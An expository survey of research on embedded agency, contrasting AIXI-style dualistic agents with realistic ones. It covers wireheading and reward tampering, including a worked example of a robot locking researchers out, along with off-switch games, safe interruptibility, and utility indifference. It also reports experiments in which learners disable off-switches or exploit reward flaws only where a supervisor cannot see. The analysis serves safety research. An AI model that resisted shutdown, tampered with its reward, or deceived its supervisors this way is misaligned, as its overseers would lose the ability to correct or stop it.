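| Enter a hot room for a bonus of 2; the heat damages its processor, and it then earns 0.2 per cycle | 52 | 22 | Enters |
| Spend 10 unpaid cycles fitting a faster processor, and then earn 0.8 per cycle | 45 | 72 | Declines |
| Drop an anvil on its server for an expected bonus of 0.3 | 50.3 | 0 | Drops it |

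The hot room may be a worse danger in practice than the anvil, because a damaged agent keeps acting. Orseau and Ring point out in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (2012) that the environment can also alter a real agent's memory, because that memory is part of the environment. If someone deleted an AIXI-like robot's records of an earlier accident in the hot room, the robot would accept the edited records as its true history and go in again.

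Bill Hibbard proves in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that an optimal dualistic agent with enough computing power will not choose to modify itself. He assumes that the environment can affect the agent only through its percepts, and that the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement. Neither assumption protects the machine in the table, because heat reaches its processor without passing through its percepts, and the machine enters the room to get the bonus, not to change its policy.

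### A game that Rob can win only by rewriting itself

The agent in the hot room goes wrong because it makes a false prediction, but Soares describes a game in which an agent could predict everything correctly and still lose. He set it in Botworld, a toy universe that he and Benja Fallenstein wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation that researches the safety of advanced AI. According to MIRI's *New Report*, Botworld is a cellular automaton, a grid of squares that changes step by step under fixed rules, built for studying agents that modify themselves. Each robot on the grid carries a small computer whose program sits in registers that other robots can read.

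The game in *Failures of an Embodied AIXI* (2014) has two squares and lasts five steps. A robot called Rob starts on the left with cargo worth \$1, and a robot called Omega starts on the right with cargo worth \$100. The player's score is the value of everything that robots in the left square hold at the end. Omega will drop its cargo in the third step if Rob has committed to dropping its own in the same step. Omega can't simulate Rob's whole program, so it checks whether Rob's first eight registers contain a simple program, in a fixed format, that will drop the cargo and then wait.

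To win, Rob moves right, puts the required program into its registers, makes the trade, picks up the \$100 and goes home. The last of the eight registers may hold code that runs after the trade, so Rob can get home without breaking the commitment. Soares wrote a short program that does this.

AIXItl cannot win this game, however long it trains. It controls only Rob's output register, which holds the robot's next command. The other registers still hold AIXItl itself, so Omega never finds the program it is looking for and keeps its cargo. Soares lets the player repeat the game any number of times, with Rob's memory intact between rounds, but AIXItl never gets the \$100, even by accident.

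Soares argues that even the full AIXI, with unlimited computing power, would fail in a version of Botworld that could contain it. More computation lets an agent choose better among its actions, but here no sequence of commands wins. After enough rounds, AIXI could correctly predict that Omega will keep the cargo whatever command it sends. To win, AIXI would have to change its own program, but its formula does not include that as an action.

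Soares grants that an AIXItl outside Botworld could design a winning program for Rob, so the failure comes from where AIXItl runs rather than from the difficulty of the problem. One commenter objected that Soares's short program wins because its author knew the rules, not because it models itself better. The commenter expected that AIXItl, if its output were connected to its own registers, would replace itself with something useless before it had learned the game, as would any agent that started without detailed knowledge of its environment.

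This objection is fair. Soares does not offer a general learner that wins, and he admits that we can say little about an agent that chooses its own new code, not even whether its successor will still have a world model. But the game does show that some other program within AIXItl's limits does better than AIXItl once AIXItl has to run inside the world it acts on.

### Waste heat and copies

People rarely read an agent's code in real situations, but Soares notes that other physical traces of a computation can cause the same trouble. In a two-player version of the Heating Up game, Rob and Omega each get 2 if both cooperate. Rob can get 3, leaving Omega with 0, by using an exploit that takes a long calculation to find. But Omega has a thermometer, and if Rob heats up, Omega defects and both get 1.

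A sensible player would avoid the calculation and collect 2. AIXItl runs a vast number of programs before every action, so it heats up even when it cooperates. It could learn that Omega always defects, but none of its actions would make it compute less.

Copies of the agent raise a different problem. Suppose two servers run the same deterministic program in identical rooms, with identical histories. Each copy can press "share" or "keep". If both share, each gets 2. If both keep, each gets 1. If they press different buttons, the one that keeps gets 3 and the other gets 0. The copies will always press the same button, so the only possible results are 2 each or 1 each. But an agent that treats its own action as free and the other copy's as fixed will reason that keeping always earns 1 more, so both copies keep and get 1 each.

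AIXI's hypothesis class includes environments in which its twin always presses the same button it does, so it could discover the match by trying "share". But two copies that have always pressed "keep" have no evidence favouring such an environment over one in which the twin presses "keep" regardless. Meulemans and colleagues argue that agents that predict themselves can reason about others running similar algorithms, and can cooperate in ways that decoupled agents cannot.

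Copying also leaves AIXI's goal unclear. Its formula adds up a single stream of rewards. If engineers offered to copy the agent to a second server and delete the original, the formula would not determine whether the copy's rewards counted.

### When an agent can fake its inputs and lose its code

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), studied AIXI-like agents whose code the environment can read and rewrite. They first considered agents whose code was safe from this, and gave them a "delusion box". In each cycle the agent sends an ordinary action and a program that the box uses to alter or replace any input from the world before it reaches the agent. They compared four agents that plan in the same way but have different goals.

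| Agent | What it seeks | What it does with the box while its code is safe | What it does when the environment can rewrite its code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | Reward | Sets its reward to the maximum | Uses the box and guards its code |
| Goal-seeking | Observations showing that a set goal has been reached, preferably soon | Feeds itself those observations | May find a safe place and then use the box, or may pursue the real goal |
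| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Feeds itself a predictable sequence | Guards its code, but using the box blinds it to threats |
| Knowledge-seeking | Observations that rule out as many candidate environments as possible | Does not use it consistently | Guards its code so that it can keep learning, and explores more timidly |

The reinforcement-learning agent may use the box without being certain that it exists. If $\bar r$ is the average reward the agent expects without the box, it will use the box once its probability that there is one exceeds $1/(2-\bar r)$, and possibly sooner. For $\bar r = 0.5$, this threshold is two-thirds. The knowledge-seeking agent has little reason to use the box because observations it creates itself reveal nothing about the more complicated world behind the box.

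In the second stage, the code is stored in the environment, and an infinitely fast outside computer runs whatever code is there. Ring and Orseau argue that an optimal reinforcement-learning agent that already knows its environment then behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to preserve its code. Their argument covers a simple case in which the code can only be replaced by a "simpleton" program that always takes the same action and sets the box to give no reward. The agent gets full reward exactly as long as it keeps its code, so the two goals coincide. They present their results as "statements" with supporting arguments, not as theorems, and extend this one to more realistic cases only by analogy.

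Their agents guard their code because the planning formula accounts for changes to it. After each cycle, the environment returns the agent's code, and the formula uses that code to make the next choice, as a realistic agent would. AIXI has the same goal as their reinforcement-learning agent and would also use the box, but its formula doesn't account for changes to its code, so it lacks that agent's reason to guard the code.

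### Caring only about inputs is a separate fault

In *Solomonoff Cartesianism*, the essay that preceded *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger lists AIXI's tendency to seize control of its reward as one symptom of its dualism. He calls this preference solipsism, though it is more commonly known as wireheading. But he also writes that dualism and wireheading can each occur without the other, and that seizing the reward, unlike dropping the anvil, is not a mistake by AIXI's own standards.

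| | Values only its inputs | Values the state of the world |
|---|---|---|
| Plans as if its rule cannot change | AIXI | A variant of AIXI by Alex Mennen, which values patterns in the environment itself |
| Takes changes to its rule into account | The reinforcement-learning agent of Ring and Orseau, once its code is part of the environment | A realistic agent with a goal about the world |

Giving an agent a goal about its world model is not enough to solve the problem of modelling itself. An agent that wanted a clean laboratory, but still planned like AIXI, could decide to throw out its own server and expect to carry on cleaning. jimrandomh, a commenter on *The Problem with AIXI*, had argued that an agent with such a goal could find itself in its model, so the problem would disappear immediately. Another commenter, matheist, asked how anyone would build an agent that cares about the world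 when it has only its perceptions to go on.

Everitt and colleagues give another example that distinguishes the two faults. An agent plays chess through a text interface, and a bug lets it submit a command that replaces its goal with one that is always fully satisfied. An agent sends the command if it judges the future by whatever goal it will have at that time. A realistic agent refuses, because its future self would play worse chess. An ignorant agent assigns the same value to sending the command and not sending it, so it might send it by accident.

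Everitt and colleagues warn that even their realistic agent might tamper with the chess program so that it reports high rewards for lost games. This tampering would change the agent's percepts but not its goal. A dualistic agent can also plan this, because the chess program is part of the environment.

*Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) tested this with a working approximation of AIXI. The agent moved around grids between 7 and 20 squares wide, looking for a dispenser that sometimes gave a reward. Stepping on a blue tile set all future rewards to about $10^{16}$. Agents with little computing power sometimes missed the tile, but those that planned far enough ahead consistently stepped on it. In other versions, the tile changed the rule that assigns rewards or made every square look like a dispenser, and the agent again chose the tile.

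Majha and colleagues call this agent partially embedded because its actions can corrupt its percepts. But the tile does not change the planning rule, so AIXI's formula can represent it like any other feature of the environment. The experiment shows that an agent can take over its reward without a model of its own hardware. It does not show whether an agent could discover such an opportunity unaided, because this agent knew everything about the layout from the start except the dispenser's position.

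### A dualistic agent among people

AIXI can model people even though it leaves itself out of its world model. Human brains are physical systems that a program can in principle simulate, and Bensinger accepts that AIXI could predict people's behavior as accurately as anyone else can. If people control its reward, it has a strong reason to learn how they behave.

Suppose the laboratory robot receives its reward when a researcher presses a key, and it now receives 0.5 per cycle with 1,000 cycles left. If it held the key down itself, it would receive 1 per cycle. If the researchers would pull it away after 10 cycles and put it back to work, its total would rise only from 500 to 505. If it first spent 20 cycles without reward locking them out, its total would be 980. The key, the door and the researchers are all ordinary objects in its world model, so the robot can form this plan without knowing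 where its own computation takes place.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) argues that because people can see how tampering would raise an agent's reward, there is no principled reason an advanced learning system could not. The robot's plan could still fail for reasons it cannot anticipate, such as damage to its server. But a plan that ends with the robot destroying itself may harm the researchers first.

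### Whether such an agent could improve itself

Bensinger doubted that dualistic agents would become so capable. "Cartesians don't recursively self-improve," he wrote in *Solomonoff Cartesianism*, because they do not think their thoughts are made of the same stuff as their fingers. He expected AIs based on AIXI to be weak and unpredictable. In the essay's discussion, he said his main worry was that such AIs would never become generally intelligent and would distract the researchers best suited to building a safe general intelligence.

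Xia suggests rewarding AIXI whenever it does something to its hardware that looks like an upgrade. Bensinger replies in *The Problem with AIXI* that AIXI would learn only which alterations make people press the reward button, and would not understand that an upgrade changes its later choices. A commenter on the earlier essay answered that an AI could learn from results that some changes to itself lead to more reward.

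The commenter's method would work for familiar upgrades. Suppose engineers add a memory module to a limited machine three times, and its reward rises by 0.05 per cycle each time. A short rule linking reward to the number of modules fits this history, so the machine would have a reason to install a fourth. It would treat the modules as something that makes the world give more reward, without knowing that they improve its choices. This rule would not help it redesign its own planning code or foresee that a module would corrupt its memory.

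A dualistic agent can also get around its blind spot by building other machines. AIXItl could write a winning program for Rob as long as AIXItl itself was not running on Rob. A dualistic agent could design a separate AI, test it and use it as a tool, and that AI need not have the same blind spot. The agent could not fully simulate a machine too complex for its own hypotheses, but human engineers also build machines that they cannot fully simulate.

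An AI can also be dangerous without improving itself. The plan to lock out the researchers did not require self-improvement, and people can upgrade an AI that does not know how to upgrade itself. Bensinger expected such upgrades to become slow and difficult because the AI could give little help with changes to its own design. That forecast is plausible for an AI built closely on AIXI, but no theorem supports it, and it sets no limit on how capable the AI could already be when upgrades become difficult.

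One reader hoped that a dualistic AI's failure to model itself might serve as a safeguard. An AI looking for more computing power might reprogram a powerful computer nearby without recognizing it as the one it runs on, and so destroy itself. This would prevent serious harm only if the AI reached its own computer before it had done such harm with other people's, and nothing in its planning guarantees that order.

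## Whether an agent blind to its hardware leaves its off-switch alone

An agent that cannot foresee its own destruction may also be unable to foresee its own shutdown. If so, the blindness that lets it drop an anvil on its server could also make it easier to control, because it would see no reason to guard its off-switch.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) lists ignorance as one of four ways to stop an agent from resisting shutdown. An ignorant agent cannot learn that anyone could switch it off or alter it. Designers could also make the agent indifferent to shutdown, leave it uncertain about its goal, or make it prefer shutdown by giving it negative rewards, as Martin and colleagues propose. Everitt and colleagues warn that their realistic agents, which foresee changes to their own policy, may resist people who want to correct them.

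Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, gives DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero as an example of a program that people can easily switch off. MuZero does not represent the fact that people can shut it down, and it could not stop them if it did, so whether it shuts down depends only on what people want. Because its inability to resist would be enough to ensure this, MuZero is weak evidence about whether a robot that can reach its own switch would leave it alone.

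### The case for safety

An agent needs no survival instinct to resist shutdown. It only has to notice that it will earn less, or achieve less of its goal, once it is off. The argument that blindness prevents this has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An agent spends effort on resisting shutdown only if it predicts that a press of the switch would lower its expected reward.
2. An agent that cannot represent its own shutdown never makes this prediction.
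3. It therefore spends nothing on resistance.

Thornley's theorems support the first premise. They concern an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. Under conditions that seem mild, an agent that prefers that the button stay unpressed will try to prevent a press, and one that prefers a press will try to cause it. Agents that discriminate finely enough between outcomes to be useful will often have one preference or the other. The more patient they are, the more they will give up now to influence a later press.

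All the probabilities in these theorems are the agent's own beliefs. If an agent expects the same future whether or not someone presses the button, it has no preference about the button to which the theorems could apply, even if it is wrong about that future. The argument is valid, but its second premise is true of fewer agents than it seems, and its conclusion does not protect the switch as well as it appears to.

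### Ten steps and a switch

Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 per step for ten steps, and people will press its off-switch after step 5. The agent can disable the switch early on, but this takes one step, during which it earns nothing. Removing the switch's battery also takes one step and disables the switch, but brings a reward of 2.

| Plan | Total that an informed agent predicts | Total that a blind agent predicts | Total it would get |
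|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Disable the switch | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Take the battery | 11 | 11 | 11 |

If the battery is out of reach, the informed agent compares 5 with 9 and disables the switch. The blind agent compares 10 with 9, leaves the switch alone, and shuts down after step 5.

The informed agent may disable the switch even if it is unsure that a press is coming. If it gives the press probability $g$, it expects $10-5g$ from leaving the switch alone, so it disables the switch whenever $g$ is above 20%. Its choice also depends on how much it discounts later steps. If it values each step at half the one before, the five steps it stands to lose are worth only 0.06 at the outset, so it leaves the switch alone. At nine-tenths, they are worth 2.4, so it disables the switch because it gives up only 1 by doing so.

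When the battery is within reach, both agents take it. The blind agent has no preference between shutting down and staying on, which researchers call shutdown indifference, so it makes no effort to resist shutdown or to bring it about. But it also makes no effort to preserve the switch, and it will break the switch for any gain above 1. Once it has taken the battery, people can no longer use the switch to stop it.

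### How a blind agent learns what the switch does

The blind agent in the table had no experience of the switch. Now suppose that people repeatedly put it through the same ten steps, with the battery out of reach, and that it remembers earlier runs. Each time someone presses the switch after step 5, the rewards stop until the next run.

The agent considers two explanations. The first is that rewards fail halfway through a tenth of all runs, whatever anyone does to the switch. The second is that pressing the switch stops the rewards. The second takes six more bits to describe, so it starts out 64 times less probable. Each interrupted run multiplies the second explanation's odds by 10, which raises its probability to 14% after one such run and 61% after two.

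Disabling the switch gains 4 if the second explanation is right and loses 1 if the first is right, so the expected gain is positive once the probability of the second exceeds 20%. An agent that looks ahead only to the end of the current run therefore leaves the switch alone after one press and disables it after two. It has learned that the switch affects its rewards, but still nothing about its processor.

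AIXI can learn that pressing its off-switch stops its rewards, because its hypothesis class includes every environment in which a button does this. Its world model omits its hardware but can still include the switch's effects. Conversely, an agent could know exactly where its processor is and still plan as if pressing the switch had no effect. Of these two omissions, only omitting the switch's effects removes the reason to resist shutdown, and a dualistic agent omits them only until it learns them from experience.

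How soon the agent learns to resist shutdown depends on how a shutdown enters its record. If the switch cuts the power and the agent later resumes with its memory intact, its next percept directly follows the last one. AIXI counts rewards by cycle, not by clock time, so the pause loses it no reward and gives it no reason to resist. If another part of the system keeps logging rewards of 0 while the agent cannot act, the agent's history shows a loss that began when the switch was pressed. Engineers who test a switch many times may therefore teach the agent to avoid it if their equipment logs those zeros. A permanent shutdown teaches the agent nothing, because it happens only once, but the agent may already have learned to resist from temporary ones.

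### Treating an interruption as the agent's own choice

In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong looked for a way to interrupt a learning agent repeatedly without teaching it to avoid or seek interruptions. Their example is a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when the robot is out in the rain, someone has to shut it down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. If we ignore the time it takes to go outside, these interruptions cut the average reward for outdoor work from 1 to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, even though its owners consider the outdoor work more important.

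The robot goes wrong because it treats the interruptions as part of its task. Orseau and Armstrong propose to leave its observations alone and to override its behaviour for a while, so that it looks as if the agent itself decided to act differently. In their model, $I(h)$ says whether to interrupt after history $h$, and $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ is the policy that takes over, such as stepping back from a cliff or standing still. The agent then follows

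$$\text{INT}_\theta(\pi)(a\mid h)=\theta_t I(h)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a\mid h)+\bigl(1-\theta_t I(h)\bigr)\,\pi(a\mid h)$$

where $\pi$ is its ordinary policy. The number $\theta_t$ is the probability that the override takes effect once someone has pressed the button. It has to start below 1, because constant interruptions could keep the agent from ever exploring some situations, but it must approach 1 over time.

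An agent is safely interruptible if the behaviour it learns while being interrupted tends towards what would be best if it were never interrupted again. An agent can meet this standard after thousands of interruptions, and can remember them all, as long as it does not plan around them.

Two common learning methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, differ on this point. Q-learning values a move using the best move available next, while Sarsa uses the next move the agent actually makes. Suppose an override forces the ten-step agent to stand still from step 6 on. At step 5, the best next move is to keep working, so Q-learning assigns 10 to leaving the switch alone and 9 to disabling it. Sarsa uses the forced standing still instead, so it assigns 5 to leaving the switch alone and 9 to disabling it.

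Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not. The proof for Sarsa uses a world with two places. In the first, the agent can stay and earn 0.9 per step, or earn 1 by moving to the second. There it can keep earning 1 per step, but people may force it to take an action that earns nothing. If each reward counts half as much as the one before, staying is worth 1.8, while moving is worth 2 if nobody interrupts and at most 1.75 if interruptions succeed at least half the time. An agent that takes the interruptions into account therefore stays where nobody can interrupt it. A small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible: it updates its estimates with a move drawn from its own policy, regardless of the move the override imposed.

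Neither method models the agent's hardware, but only one learns to avoid interruptions, because the two methods assume different future actions. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes the key to this approach as treating the modifications as internal to the agent rather than imposed by the environment.

The proof for Q-learning assumes a finite world in which the agent can get from any state to any other. Orseau and Armstrong also wanted a result for agents as general as AIXI. AIXI itself does not qualify because it may stop exploring, so they used an agent that Tor Lattimore and Hutter defined in 2011. This agent goes through a numbered list of deterministic computable environments, follows the best policy for the first one that fits its history, and occasionally acts at random for a stretch. With slight changes, it is safely interruptible in a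 weaker sense, in which its shortfall goes to zero only when averaged over time.

This result shows that great generality does not by itself make an agent resist interruption. But the guarantee applies to a switch that sometimes fails. The proof sets the probability that an interruption takes effect at $\theta_t = 1-1/\log(t+1)$, which with natural logarithms is about 93% after a million steps and reaches 99% only after about $10^{43}$. Q-learning permits a faster schedule that reaches 99% after 10,000 visits to a state. Orseau and Armstrong leave open how much faster the probability could rise without losing the guarantee. Engineers can avoid the problem by letting the agent finish learning and then adding a perfectly reliable override to its finished policy.

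### The same blindness towards switches and whisky

Langlois and Everitt extended this work to all kinds of action corruption. Their model, the modified-action Markov decision process, adds one function to the standard description of a learning task. The function $\mathcal{P}_A(a\mid\pi,s)$ gives the probability that action $a$ happens in state $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$. It can represent an operator's override, a worn motor or a damaged processor. Because it can depend on the whole policy, it can also represent a supervisor who inspects the agent's program before letting it continue.

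They distinguish two ways an agent might resist such modifications. It can steer towards states where modifications are rarer, for example by disabling an off-switch or hiding from its supervisor. Or it can choose a policy that does not trigger them, for example by looking harmless to an inspector.

Their experiments compared Q-learning with two versions of Sarsa and an evolution strategy. Virtual Sarsa updates its estimates using a move from the agent's own policy, while empirical Sarsa uses the move actually carried out. The evolution strategy tries out whole policies and favours those that earn more reward, without assuming how one step leads to the next. In the off-switch world, the agent has to pass a square on its way to a goal where a supervisor may stop it for good. It can prevent this by first making a detour to a button that disables the switch. The other test was the whisky world,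 where a drink scrambles the agent's later moves.

| Method | Which later actions it counts on | Disables the off-switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best ones available | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Those its own policy selects | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Those carried out | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | None; it compares total rewards | Yes | No |

No method did what its designers would want in both worlds. The methods that left the switch alone also drank, because in both worlds something replaces the actions the learner selected, and the learner either accounts for this or doesn't. A robot whose learning ignores an operator's override will also ignore a fault that makes its arm twitch.

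In a third experiment, a supervisor runs the agent's policy in a simulation before letting the agent act in reality. The agent can do a task in either setting, honestly or by exploiting a flaw in the reward. Honest work earns a reward of 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting the flaw earns 1 more in each. If the policy exploits the flaw in the simulation, the supervisor aborts the real task, which reduces the agent's reward by 3.

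Q-learning and virtual Sarsa chose reality and exploited the flaw both there and in the simulation, so the supervisor caught them every time. Empirical Sarsa accounted for the abort and chose the simulation, where it could exploit the flaw without penalty. The evolution strategy found the policy with the highest reward, exploiting the flaw in reality but not in the simulation. Each method reached the same policy in all 100 of its training runs.

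Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and virtual Sarsa arguably the best of the four here, even though they earn less reward, because they make the faulty reward obvious to the supervisor. This is the strongest experimental evidence that blindness is safe, since an agent that does not plan around its supervisor does not learn to deceive it either. But the evidence comes from very small worlds, and the agents are blind only to modifications of their actions. If the supervisor punished a Q-learning agent by lowering its reward in a certain room, the agent would learn to avoid that room, as any other learner would.

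Designers can get the right behaviour in both worlds by recording the move Q-learning selected when whisky or a fault interferes, and the move carried out when an operator intervenes. Q-learning then treats the operator's intervention as its own move and does not plan around it. Langlois and Everitt point out that this is possible only when the modification depends solely on what the policy selects in the current state, which excludes the supervisor with the simulation. Someone must also sort the causes of interference in advance, including causes that nobody has seen yet.

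The same conflict arises for AIXI. Wyeth's off-policy AIXI can discover that a magnet corrupts its actions, and it could discover in the same way that an operator's button does too. It would then have the same reason as the informed agent to disable the button. The standard version learns nothing about either the magnet or the operator. A fix that teaches an agent to protect its hardware from accidents may therefore also teach it to protect that hardware from people.

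### A robot that has a reason to keep its switch

The opposite approach gives the agent a good model of the switch and of the person beside it. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study a robot that wants whatever a particular human wants but is not sure what that is. The robot considers an action worth $U_a$ to the human, who knows this value. It can go ahead without asking, which includes disabling the switch; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and wait for the human to let it proceed or switch it off.

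Let $\pi^H(U_a)$ be the probability that the human lets the robot proceed when the action is worth $U_a$. The robot's incentive to wait is what it gains over its best alternative:

$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\pi^H(U_a)\,U_a\bigr]-\max\{\mathbb{E}[U_a],\,0\}$$

Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 0.7 probability of being worth 10 and a 0.3 probability of being worth −10. Going ahead has an expected value of 4. A perfectly rational human would allow only the good action, so waiting has an expected value of 7 and $\Delta$ is 3. The robot defers because it would learn from a press that the action was bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational human, $\Delta$ is never negative, and is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

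If the human makes the wrong choice with probability $e$, waiting is worth $7-10e$, and the robot stops deferring once $e$ exceeds 30%. For a robot whose beliefs about $U_a$ follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general condition. The robot defers when

$$\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\dot\pi^H] > |\mu|\Pr(C)$$

Here $\dot\pi^H$ measures how quickly the human becomes more willing to allow an action as its value rises, and $\Pr(C)$ is the probability that the human overrules the robot's own best guess. Uncertainty about the goal and a responsive human both favour deference. If the robot has a strong opinion about the action, frequent overruling weakens its reason to defer. Wängberg and colleagues extended the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error. Their result implies that the robot prefers waiting to going ahead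 if the harm it expects the human to prevent is greater than the benefit it expects the human to block.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues remark that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not defer to the toddler, because the car can work out what to do and the toddler cannot. Designers also cannot secure deference by making a robot as uncertain as possible about what people want, since it then could not choose any action worth proposing.

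The result depends on how the robot models the human. If it treats a press as a random event, as likely for good actions as for bad ones, a press carries no information about the action, and waiting is never better than the best alternative. AIXI can model people in detail, but this would not make it defer, because its goal is its own reward and not what the person at the switch wants. It would use a press to predict its future reward, not to correct a mistake in its goal.

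*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) objects that deference fails when the robot's model is wrong, which is when people most need the switch, since a shutdown button is meant to work after every other assurance has failed. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework to which the off-switch game belongs.) To defer reliably, the robot would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a related weakness: if the robot can learn about the goal in some other way, it may disable the switch, learn about the goal that way, and then decide for itself whether to shut down.

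A blind agent does not have these weaknesses. Because it never expects a press, it will not calculate that the human is probably mistaken, even if its reward or its view of people is wrong. But unlike the blind agent, the deferring robot has a reason to preserve its switch. With a rational human, the switch in the numerical example is worth 3 to the robot, so it would leave a battery worth 2 where it is. It would even give up as much as 3 to repair a broken switch before acting.

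### Leaving a switch alone and keeping it working

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) requires a corrigible, or correctable, agent to at least tolerate attempts to alter it or turn it off, and not to deceive or manipulate its programmers. The agent should also tend to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons, or at least report that they are broken. When it changes itself or builds other agents, it must preserve people's ability to shut it down. Arbital's *Utility indifference* similarly aims for an AI that wants to preserve its shutdown button but does not try to prevent or cause a press.

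Blindness can satisfy the first of these demands but doesn't help with the last two. Soares and colleagues prove something close to this for a different design. They give an agent one goal for normal operation and another for after someone presses the button, then add a compensation that makes the agent expect the same total value in both cases. Until someone presses the button, this agent acts exactly like one that believes nobody will press it. It won't give up even a little value to influence whether someone presses the button or, for the same reason, to make sure that a press works.

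Their example is a construction project in which the agent writes the software that controls the heavy machinery. Suppose that making the machines stop when someone presses the button would lower the agent's utility by 1 in normal operation, and that leaving them running after a press would be 100 worse by the standards of the shutdown goal. The agent leaves out the stopping routine because the compensation raises its utility after a press to the level it expects without one. This cancels the loss of 100, and the agent keeps the 1 it saved. A blind agent makes the same choice because the 100 never enters its calculation. In both cases someone can switch off the original agent while its machines keep working. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes that ignorance and indifference are equivalent in a certain sense.

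Blind agents also cannot prepare for a shutdown. Orseau and Armstrong raise the case of a robot that its operators interrupt every night at 2 a.m. The operators would want it to put down whatever it is carrying five minutes beforehand, but an agent that always acts as if nobody will interrupt it again would carry on with its task. Orseau and Armstrong suspect that this problem needs a completely different solution.

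One remedy is to penalise the agent for touching the switch. Soares and colleagues distrust penalties, because an agent with a reason to resist shutdown will search for a method that the penalty does not cover. A blind agent has no such reason, so a small penalty can be more effective. In the ten-step example, the blind agent gains only 1 more by taking the battery than by leaving the switch alone, so any penalty above 1 deters it. The informed agent gains 6, and would gain more with more steps left. But the small penalty stops working once the blind agent has learned what a press does to its rewards.

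*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward, added up over time, can meet all five of the conditions that Soares and colleagues set for a shutdown button in every environment of a broad class. It instead proposes several rewards in strict order of priority, so that the agent considers its task only after it has satisfied the rewards for safety. A dualistic agent could follow such a rule, since a switch on the wall is an ordinary object in its world model. But a shutdown also depends on the cable behind the wall, the relay at the other end and the person who knows which button to press. The designers would have to name all of these in the rule, because an agent that does not know what the switch is for cannot work out what else a shutdown depends on.

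## Planning in a model where the off-switch has no effect

Designers can let an agent learn exactly what its off-switch does and still have it choose its actions as if a press would change nothing. Such an agent could stay indifferent to the switch however much it learned. A blind agent stays indifferent only until it learns what a press does to its rewards, which took two presses in the ten-step example.

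### Paying the agent for being switched off

Stuart Armstrong made an early proposal of this kind in his 2010 report *Utility indifference*. He imagined an AI whose goals nobody fully understands, watched by a guard with a finger on a detonator. An AI that wanted to keep pursuing its goals would have to take control of the guard or the explosives before it turned against people. But if it valued being blown up exactly as much as succeeding, it would skip that step, because a simpler plan has fewer ways to fail.

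To get this indifference, Armstrong corrects the AI's utility. Take all the futures that share one history up to the moment of decision. Let $E_1$ be those in which the explosives go off and $E_0$ those in which they don't, and let $U(E_1)$ and $U(E_0)$ be the average utility the AI expects in each group. For every future $\omega$ in $E_1$, the corrected utility is

$$v(\omega)=u(\omega)-U(E_1)+U(E_0)$$

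The subtraction removes what the AI expects to get if the explosives go off, and the addition gives it what it would have expected if they had not. Applying the correction doesn't require understanding the original utility $u$.

In the ten-step example, the agent expects 5 with a press and 10 without, so the correction adds 5. This makes leaving the switch alone worth 10 and disabling it worth 9, so the agent leaves it alone even though it knows that the press is coming.

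The compensation has to be the right size, though. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* examines a naive version, which gives the agent the reward it would expect once it has reached the state where people press the button. Suppose the agent could get 8 more reward from that state, but 9 by taking a detour that avoids it. The compensation is then 8, so the agent takes the detour. The paper suggests setting the compensation to the reward the agent would expect if it avoided shutdown.

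The correction is also fragile. In *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) point out that an agent that could delete the correction from its own code would neither gain nor lose by doing so. They suggest subtracting slightly less than the full amount, which gives the agent a small reason to keep the correction.

### Acting as if and believing

Armstrong and O'Rourke use the term "effective disbelief" for behaviour that ignores a possibility the agent knows to be real. They compare two agents that bet on a coin. One is certain that the coin will land tails. The other knows that it may land heads, but receives a fixed reward $c$ whenever it does, whatever it has bet. Offered a bet that wins 1 on tails and loses 1,000 on heads, both accept. If $z$ is the probability of heads, the second agent's expected reward is

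$$z\,c+(1-z)\,\mathbb{E}[R\mid\text{tails}]$$

where $R$ is its ordinary reward. It can't change $z$ or $c$, so it can only try to do well if the coin lands tails. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that the two kinds of agent behave identically for any event whose probability the agent cannot influence.

The two agents differ once the coin lands heads. The certain agent has seen something it thought was impossible, so Bayesian updating no longer determines what it should believe. The other agent allowed for this result, and its predictions remain sound. Designers could also check the other agent's world model for its estimated probability of a press, which would be useless with an agent that was actually certain no press would happen.

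But an agent can usually influence whether someone presses its shutdown button, and then the correction goes wrong. Soares and colleagues give an example in which the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Watching the toss is worth 5. The agent can also build a small arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. If the arm doesn't press the button, the coin must have landed heads, so the agent expects 10. The correction makes a press worth the same amount, so the agent values building the arm at 10. It acts as if committing to press the button after bad news could prevent the bad news. If it couldn't reach the button, it might commit to doing damage after every disappointment so that people would press it.

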